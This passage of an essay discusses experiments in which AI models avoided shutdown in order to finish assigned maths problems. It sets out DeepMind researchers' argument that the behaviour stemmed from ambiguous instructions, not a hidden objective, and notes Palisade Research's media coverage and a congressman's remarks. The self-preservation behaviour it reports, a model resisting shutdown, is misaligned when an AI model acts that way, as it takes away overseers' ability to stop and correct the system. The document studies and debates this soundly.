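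The remaining disagreement is about what the explanation implies. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* argued that a model which avoids shutdown because it would then be unable to finish a task is reasoning exactly as safety researchers fear. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that he worries much less about a goal that comes from the prompt than about one the model carries between contexts, because another sentence in the prompt can override the former. More runs of the same experiment won't settle this disagreement. But neither side's evidence justifies the term "hidden objective", since the behaviour depended so heavily on the instructions.

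The finding probably reached a much larger audience than this discussion did. Palisade Research's *Help Keep AI Under Human Control* lists coverage by CNN, CBS and Fox News, and quotes Representative Scott Perry telling a House hearing that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals". DeepMind's team disputes that reading because the goal in the experiment was to finish the maths problems the user had set. Palisade writes in the same post that behavioural research currently "mostly produces existence proofs", meaning demonstrations that a model can do something under certain conditions. Perry's audience would have understood the result better if he had mentioned the experiment's conditions.
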